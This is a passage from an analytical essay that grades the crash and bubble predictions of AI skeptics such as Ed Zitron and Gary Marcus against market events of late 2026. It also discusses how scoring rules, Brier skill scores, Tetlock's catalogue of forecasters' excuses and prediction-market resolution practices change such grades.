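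In the same interview, Zitron made a new forecast, that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without all the "insane financialization". OpenAI's $2 billion a month comes to $24 billion a year, and the monthly figures for Anthropic that Zitron quoted in April add nearly $30 billion a year. The industry's reported revenue is already well above his number. He can answer that the excess comes from investors' money and will disappear with it. To test the forecast, a grader would need to know which revenue he counts as real.

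Zitron's main argument has always been about losses. In a November 2025 interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he said he was shocked to read in 2024 that OpenAI could lose five billion dollars that year, and that the more companies he looked at, the more losses he found. In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, he called his work thorough and said this frustrates people who don't do thorough work.

Some readers think this argument holds despite his bad predictions. One of them, quoted by Tsai, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to earn too little to pay for what they have promised to buy, because programmers will switch to cheaper models that anyone can run. He thinks managers push their staff to use AI without knowing what it's good for. He also thinks that if companies build too many data centres, the losses could spread to insurers and private lenders. But he isn't sure that OpenAI or Anthropic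 will fail, and expects larger companies to absorb them eventually.

Piper also takes part of this seriously. She cites Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to cover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. She thinks the race between OpenAI and Anthropic could bankrupt one or both. And she doubts that coding alone is a big enough market to pay for all the planned data centres if the models stop improving.

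Technology investors have also warned of a bubble. Rogelberg (2026), in *Benchmark’s Bill Gurley*, reported in March that Gurley, a well-known Silicon Valley investor, thought it was about to burst. So Zitron's general worry is respectable, but his predictions went much further. Someone can believe that investors have paid too much for AI companies and still think that Cursor was worth $10 billion and that models would keep improving. Readers who defend Zitron's economics are mostly defending a more careful argument than the one he made.

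### Early or wrong

The most common excuse for a failed prediction of a crash is that the forecaster was early. A friend of Luu's was amazed to see people say this even about Zitron's claim that models wouldn't improve after 2023. The excuse makes no sense for that claim, because better models already exist and later events can't make the claim true.

Bad timing is easier to excuse in predictions about the bubble, because share prices can keep rising long after a company has become a bad investment. One Hacker News user argued that nobody can time a bubble, so Zitron's analysis matters but his predictions don't. But Zitron said the bubble would pop by June 2026. If nobody can time a bubble, he shouldn't have given a date, and he shouldn't get credit for timing if it pops later.

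Zitron (2026) complained in *Premium: Bursting Bubbles* that people tell critics that being early is the same as being wrong in order to make them give up, while those who promote AI never commit to saying who will win or when. He has a point about the promoters, many of whom have also missed their dates, but that doesn't make his own prediction any better, as Luu says about the futurists he reviewed.

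### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares did fall in November 2026. The Associated Press reported that the S&P 500 index of large US companies dropped 4.4 percent on the 5th, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, closed 11.9 percent below its October record. Investors had worried for months that AI shares were too expensive and that borrowing costs would slow data centre construction. Democrats had also just won midterm elections across the country, which raised the possibility that governments would pause construction.

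*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that Huang resigned a week later.

On 20 November the S&P 500 fell another 3.7 percent, to 6,910, more than 10 percent below its record of 6 October. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, reported that Nvidia lost 13.8 percent that day and that the Nasdaq was down for the year. Anthropic had begun trading the day before, following the largest public share offering ever. Its shares fell 9.1 percent to $88.30, still above the $83 offering price.

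Prices then recovered part of the loss. Revell (2026) reported in *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* that stocks fell in November overall but rose at the end of the month. The S&P 500 reached 7,404 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), and the Nasdaq was back above where it had started the year. Another fall in technology shares lowered the S&P 500 to 7,292 on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). That was still 5.5 percent higher than on 20 November.

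On 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus listed six-month falls of 29 percent for Nvidia, 35 percent for Oracle and 54 percent for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He wrote that these "sure look like a bubble popping to me". Three days later, in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that it looked like "game over for the current AI bubble". He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, and said he had never been able to tell when people would notice the problem.

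Marcus also doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares during a crash, and wrote that it would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion. The sale went ahead, and at one point on the first day the company was worth more than $2 trillion. The share prices imply that the offering valued it at more than $1.4 trillion. His number may therefore have been close for the offering, but investors were far keener than he expected.

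Zitron was more cautious. On 20 November, during the S&P 500's worst week in more than 18 months, he wrote that the bubble was "yet to burst", though it was clearly on the way. That means his earlier prediction that it would burst by the end of June was wrong.

It's less clear how far the fall supports the two men's reasoning. They had been writing about worries over the cost of data centres and the price of AI shares, but neither an election nor a scandal about one executive's private life shows that language models can't make money. Marcus reasonably answers that Nvidia under Huang had been financing many of its own customers, so the boom depended on one man's willingness to keep taking risks, and the scandal only exposed an existing weakness. Still, a forecaster who wants credit for this would have to show that he had pointed to that weakness before November.

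### Calls with and without a deadline

The sell-off affects the various predictions of a crash quite differently:

| Prediction | Deadline | Grade in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, August 2023: generative AI might turn out to be a dud | None | Can't be judged |
| Marcus, for 2025: AI valuations "could well" start to fall that year | End of 2025 | Probably wrong, but hedged |
| Marcus, September 2025: "peak bubble" | None, but nothing higher should follow | Right about Oracle, wrong about the market |
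| Zitron: the bubble pops "no later than Q2 2026" | 30 June 2026 | Wrong |
| Gurley, March 2026: the bubble is about to burst | "Soon" | Arguable |
| Zitron, June 2026: "approaching the end of this era" | None | Can't be judged |

The last of these comes from *Premium: The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 1)* in Where's Your Ed At, where Zitron also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "no path to profitability". Even Marcus grants that Anthropic has had one profitable quarter, though he attributes it to heavy usage and subsidies from Elon Musk.

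It is too early to mark Marcus's undated bubble claims correct, just as it was too early in March for Goldblatt's audit to mark them contradicted. Shares have fallen by more than 10 percent many times without a bubble bursting. Piper's comparison with the dot-com crash suggests a stricter standard, under which investors in the leading companies would lose most of their money. CoreWeave's shareholders may be approaching losses that large, but Anthropic's original buyers still had a gain on 20 November.

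Marcus's "peak bubble" call is easier to test than most undated predictions, because nothing higher can come after a peak. He used the phrase about the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI, and by mid-November 2026 Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 percent since then. He deserves partial credit for this, since he didn't pick Oracle in hindsight. But the overall market set new records 13 months after he announced the peak, and a month later Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion. It would be charitable to count his call as correct about the whole bubble.

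Even an early warning about a bubble is useful if prices later fall below their level on the day of the warning, because anyone who sold then would have come out ahead. Marcus's call on Oracle passes this test, but Zitron's first warning doesn't, at least for the market as a whole. The Nasdaq stood at about 16,100 when he asked in March 2024 whether AI had peaked, and it closed at 22,618 on 20 November 2026, after the worst of the selling. It would have had to fall another 29 percent to return to its March 2024 level.

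The Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, so a fairer test would use a list of AI companies fixed in advance. Prices could still fall that far, so the test can't prove that Zitron will never be right. But it can show on any given day whether his warning has paid off yet, a check that calling a prediction "early" usually doesn't allow.

In Where's Your Ed At's *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron set out the conditions he believes will burst the bubble instead of giving a date. This is better than saying only that the end is near, because a prediction about what will follow an event can fail without a deadline, as long as the event is specific enough for people to agree that it happened. If one of his conditions is met and AI companies keep raising money and growing, he will have been wrong about that condition and can't say he was early.

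## How the scoring rule changes the grade

Someone who excuses a failed prediction as "early" is applying a scoring rule, usually without stating it. Other unstated rules determine how much credit a nearly correct prediction earns and whether an easy prediction counts as much as a hard one.

### How much a partial is worth

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research and business, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 they have graded since 2018, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. That makes 48 percent if only hits count and 57 percent if each partial earns half a point, and the writers publish both figures. A grader could also leave the partials out, or give them full credit:

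| Rule for partials | All 69 predictions | Made in 2024 (5 hits, 2 partials, 3 misses) | Made in 2025 (2 hits, 5 partials, 3 misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| Half credit | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Left out | 59% | 63% | 40% |
| Full credit | 67% | 70% | 70% |

The scoring rule matters most for the newest predictions. The writers' success rate fell from 50 to 20 percent in a year if partly correct predictions earn no credit, but stayed the same if they earn full credit.

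The writers define a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", but they haven't always followed this definition. In 2023 they predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated over its misuse in the 2024 US election, and that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later neither had happened. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the first as a partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", and the second as a miss, with the comment "Not quite yet — let's give it another year". The election was still some weeks away, which was a reason to postpone grading the first prediction rather than award it half a point.

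Another prediction counts as a hit although it failed two conditions. The writers expected a small image-recognition model to match the best one's accuracy with a tenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's model scored 89.53 percent, against 90.88 for the best model, and had about a fifth as many parameters. A third verdict, a hit for the prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, is more troubling. The writers promise never to edit a prediction after publishing it, but a note beside this one records that the 2024 report "broadened" the wording to "acquires or builds".

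Readers can find these faults only because the writers publish a reason for nearly every verdict, which most self-graders don't do. Correcting all three faults would lower the half-credit score from 57 to 54 percent, a much smaller difference than the choice of scoring rule makes.

Giving credit for partly correct predictions can turn a minority of successes into a majority. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026), a website that collects forecasts from Hacker News, reports that 41 percent of the claims it has graded "came true cleanly". Based on its yearly counts, the figure would be 47 percent with half credit for partly correct claims and 53 percent with full credit.

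Timing also affects those counts. The site has graded only 169 of its 4,045 predictions about 2029, and 162 of those came true. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true early but can rarely fail early, so the first grades are nearly all successes. Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions can fail before their dates but can't be confirmed until those dates arrive.

However, partial credit explains little of the gap between Marcus's and Habryka's grades. Rounding each of Habryka's marks to 0 or 1 would only lower his total from 3.25 to 3. They disagreed about what the predictions meant, which a different scoring rule can't resolve.

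### Easy lists and hard lists

The State of AI Report argues against comparing its record with a coin flip, because most of its predictions are about unlikely events. Someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing", it says. That is right, although some of its own correct predictions were easy too. For example, it predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, and the leader drove 1.45 million.

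To allow for difficulty, a grader needs probabilities from the forecaster and from a baseline. The Brier score, which makes Zitron's confident misses so costly, is an average over all of a forecaster's predictions:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. The skill score then compares the forecaster with the baseline:

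Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1. A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they did worse.

Suppose a forecaster makes 17 predictions, gives each a 90 percent chance, and gets 16 right. Each correct prediction adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and the wrong one adds 0.81. Dividing the total of 0.97 by 17 gives a Brier score of 0.057. The table compares this score with two invented baselines, one with every prediction rated nearly certain and one with every prediction at even odds.

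| | Baseline gave each 95% | Baseline gave each 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's success rate | 94% | 94% |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Skill score | −0.03 | 0.77 |

The forecaster was right 16 times out of 17, which is slightly worse than the baseline on the easy list but excellent on the hard list.

The skill score also depends on which prediction failed. If the baseline gave 95 percent to the sixteen that came true but only 50 percent to the one that didn't, its Brier score would be 0.017 and the forecaster's skill score would be −2.3, because the forecaster was more confident than the baseline in the prediction that failed. Marcus counted 16 of 17 for 2025 without naming the miss or giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate his skill score. Market odds gave about 90 percent to one of his seventeen predictions and 72 percent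 to another, which suggests that a real baseline for his list would fall between the two invented ones.

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. The invented forecaster's 0.057 looks better than the 0.126 and 0.092 that a commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* compared for Metaculus's combined forecasts. But people mostly ask Metaculus about things they are unsure of, and a forecaster who chooses his own questions can pick ones with obvious answers.

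The largest study of expert forecasting shows how much the baseline matters. Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 political and economic experts to give probabilities for future events, usually with three possible outcomes per question. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts. Tetlock later put it at about 29,000, perhaps because he no longer counted each outcome separately.

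How well the experts did depends on the benchmark. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they barely beat "chimps", a rule that gives all three outcomes the same probability. They easily beat Berkeley undergraduates but lost to simple formulas that assumed the recent past would continue. Collins also reports that the economist Bryan Caplan thought Tetlock had been too hard on the experts. Caplan objected that the difficult questions and limited possible answers made the chimps harder to beat, and that experts would have stood out more on "dumb" questions. A skeptic's yearly list usually contains several such questions.

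Even with probabilities and a baseline, a grader still has to choose how severely to penalize a confident mistake. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says the site bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave it no chance gets minus infinity. Brooks once said he was "100% sure" of his "no earlier than" dates. If he had made thirty such predictions and one had failed, his Brier score would be 0.03, which is close to perfect, but his logarithmic score would be infinitely bad. Both rules reward forecasters for stating what they really believe, but only the Brier score limits the penalty for a single mistake.

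### What Tetlock did with the excuses

Tetlock also recorded what his experts told him when they turned out to be wrong. He compared their answers with the debate over the invasion of Iraq in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (Tetlock, 2005), the opening chapter of his book on the study. Some supporters of the war insisted that searchers would still find weapons of mass destruction, or that Saddam Hussein's allies had moved them to Syria. Others admitted overestimating the arsenal but thought it had been prudent to do so. Tetlock argued that such debates can't end while each side insists on "scoring its own performance".

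LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, summarises the seven defences that Tetlock catalogued:

1. The test of the forecast was flawed.
2. An unlikely shock from outside interfered.
3. The event almost happened.
4. The forecast was right but just off on timing.
5. Nobody can predict this kind of thing.
6. It was the right mistake to make.
7. It was bad luck.

Zitron's readers defend him by saying that he was off on timing, and one argued that nobody can time a bubble. The State of AI Report gives partial credit when something approached a threshold without crossing it, but it rejects the timing excuse, at least in principle. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, but the report still counted the prediction as a miss,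 on the grounds that a one-year deadline should penalise early forecasts.

An excuse can be valid. Events do sometimes almost happen, and a grader who ignores this treats a forecaster who was nearly right like one who was badly wrong. Tetlock therefore adjusted the scores to see whether the excuses would change his results. He had found that "hedgehogs", experts who relied on one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them a little. Hedgehogs also used the seven defences more, so they had more to gain from a lenient grader.

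In an invented example, one expert gives an event a 90 percent chance, another gives it 60 percent, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.36. A grader who thinks the event nearly happened could give credit for a near miss by setting the outcome at 0.3 instead of 0, which reduces the penalties to 0.36 and 0.09. The first expert's penalty falls by more but is still higher. The two penalties are equal only if the grader sets the outcome at 0.75.

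Tetlock's own adjustments had a similar effect, according to LeCompte's summary:

| Adjustment | Effect on the gap between hedgehogs and foxes |
|---|---|
| Allowing for the difficulty of the questions | Both groups scored better, but the hedgehogs did not catch up |
| Extra credit for being right with an extreme probability | No reasonable bonus made up for the hedgehogs' misses |
| Allowing for disputes about what had happened | Both groups raised such disputes about equally often, so the gap remained |
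| Partial credit for near misses | The gap narrowed, but only implausibly large credit closed it |

Collins writes more bluntly that all the attempts to help the hedgehogs failed. The two accounts agree for any amount of credit a reasonable grader would give, so in Tetlock's data changing the rule moved the scores but not the ranking. That is a strong result, but it depends on everyone having answered comparable questions. Marcus, Brooks and Zitron each chose their own questions, so a change of rule could easily change which of them looks best.

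Collins also reports that experts often excused their own near misses and almost never their rivals'. This suggests testing any lenient rule by applying it to the other side. Someone who forgives Zitron for saying the bubble would pop by June 2026 should also forgive Musk for saying in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive the next year, because both can answer that the predicted event is still coming.

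A forecaster with a poor score can still be useful. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. He and Armstrong argue that a sincere hedgehog is useful for this, and that one who drifts towards the consensus only becomes a redundant fox. That is a good reason to read Zitron or Marcus even if their dates are wrong, but it doesn't justify raising their grades.

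### Rules agreed in advance

One of Brooks's readers wanted credible scorecards to go on a third-party platform. The journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock had made a similar case in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), calling for a neutral arbiter that both sides respected, scoring rules set beforehand, public data, and claims clear enough to pass the "clairvoyance test". A claim passes if someone who could see the future would know whether it came true without asking what the forecaster meant. "No GPT-5" in 2024 passes, but "Modest lasting corporate adoption" is too vague, and Marcus and Habryka could have avoided much of their argument by agreeing on a percentage of companies.

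Stated probabilities would help almost as much. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent depending on the context. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a forecast of 10 percent and 0.01 for a forecast of 90 percent. Forecasters sometimes object that exact numbers would give a false impression of precision. Mellers, Tetlock and Zeckhauser tested this with 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing the numbers with broad verbal categories consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra precision contained real information.

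An auditor can estimate the missing probabilities, as Luu did when he assigned 99.9999 percent to some of Zitron's claims. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues developed a more systematic way to score such forecasts in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). It would be fairer to have several readers infer each probability before anyone knows the outcome, because their disagreement would show how vague the claim was. It would be better still for forecasters to state the probabilities themselves.

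Tetlock and his colleagues also entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, which chose more than 200 questions between 2011 and 2013 on subjects such as oil prices and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team beat four others, and its best methods for combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. Kurzweil gave his predictions for 2009 almost the same score, but he had chosen, interpreted and graded them himself.

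Question sites such as Metaculus and Manifold take over part of this work. On Manifold, anyone can open a market, and the person who opens it normally decides the result. Metaculus checks questions before publishing them and resolves them itself. Some questions on both sites still can't be settled cleanly, and Metaculus has two standard labels for these, "Ambiguous" and "Annulled". A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* said the two sites tend to fail in opposite ways. According to the commenter, it is "not uncommon" on Metaculus for a technicality to lead to a resolution most people think is wrong, while typical Manifold questions are far too vague. The commenter also thought that demanding more precision on Manifold would stop many people from asking anything.

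The only available count of disputes covers a third site, Polymarket, where people bet real money. OracleMangle, a website that rates markets by their risk of a dispute, counted 1,654 formal disputes in more than 164,000 markets between November 2023 and April 2026, or 1.0 percent. That figure is rough, because OracleMangle also gives rates of 1.5 percent for the safest markets and 19.6 percent for the riskiest, and the average can't be lower than the rate for the safest group. OracleMangle lists those rates as 0.6 and 8.2 times the baseline, which implies an average of about 2.4 percent.

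Both averages are low, but questions about AI skeptics would probably do worse. One disputed market was about whether Joe Biden would be "senile" during a debate, and its rules required "clear signs" without defining them. OracleMangle warns traders about words such as "significant" and "major" in its guide to checking markets. Marcus's predictions are full of words like these, including "massive", "modest" and "major".

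When an outcome is unclear, a market can also give partial credit. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a guide for people who run markets, recommends resolving some unclear markets to a probability, such as "75% YES", instead of cancelling them. This is the same adjustment as setting a near miss's outcome at 0.75, but it applies to everyone who bet, so nobody can claim it and deny it to a rival.

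### Questions too narrow for the claim

Skeptics can fairly object that a question precise enough to resolve may miss what they care about. A skeptic who agreed to be judged only on the market for GPT-5's release in 2024 would have won, but anyone impressed by reasoning models would have called the win a technicality.

The economist John Cochrane raised a related objection to Tetlock's study. He argued that experts with one big theory are good at conditional forecasts, such as how a given policy would affect the economy, but that Tetlock had mostly asked for unconditional ones. Zitron now makes conditional forecasts when he describes what would burst the bubble.

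Gardner and Tetlock thought the objection deserved a test but doubted that it would vindicate the experts. When a government adopts something close to the policy and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can insist that it wasn't quite the right policy. There was also no evidence that experts were better at predicting policies than at predicting their consequences. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson replied that a grader can score only the forecasts whose conditions came true. This takes many more forecasts. If each condition has a one in five chance of being met, a grader needs about 100 forecasts to get 20 that can be scored. Hanson found it "a bit suspicious" that the study's critics hadn't offered to help design a fairer study.

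Gardner and Tetlock thought famous commentators had good reasons to stay away. Their readers expect exceptional foresight, so even a fairly good score would disappoint, and a bad one could ruin the commentator's reputation. Marcus is a partial exception, since he has repeatedly offered large bets on written terms. But Metaculus's series *Gary Marcus* contains only six questions, while Goldblatt's audit extracted 2,218 claims from his newsletter.

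Opponents can agree beforehand how much each result should count for or against a broad claim, since no single question can stand in for it. Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that rival camps make "reputational bets", in which both promise to become more or less confident depending on how a particular test turns out. Marcus and a critic could do this for his claim that symbolic tools deserve much of the credit for AI's recent proofs. Before anyone tested a model without Lean, each would write down how far a high or a low success rate would change their mind.
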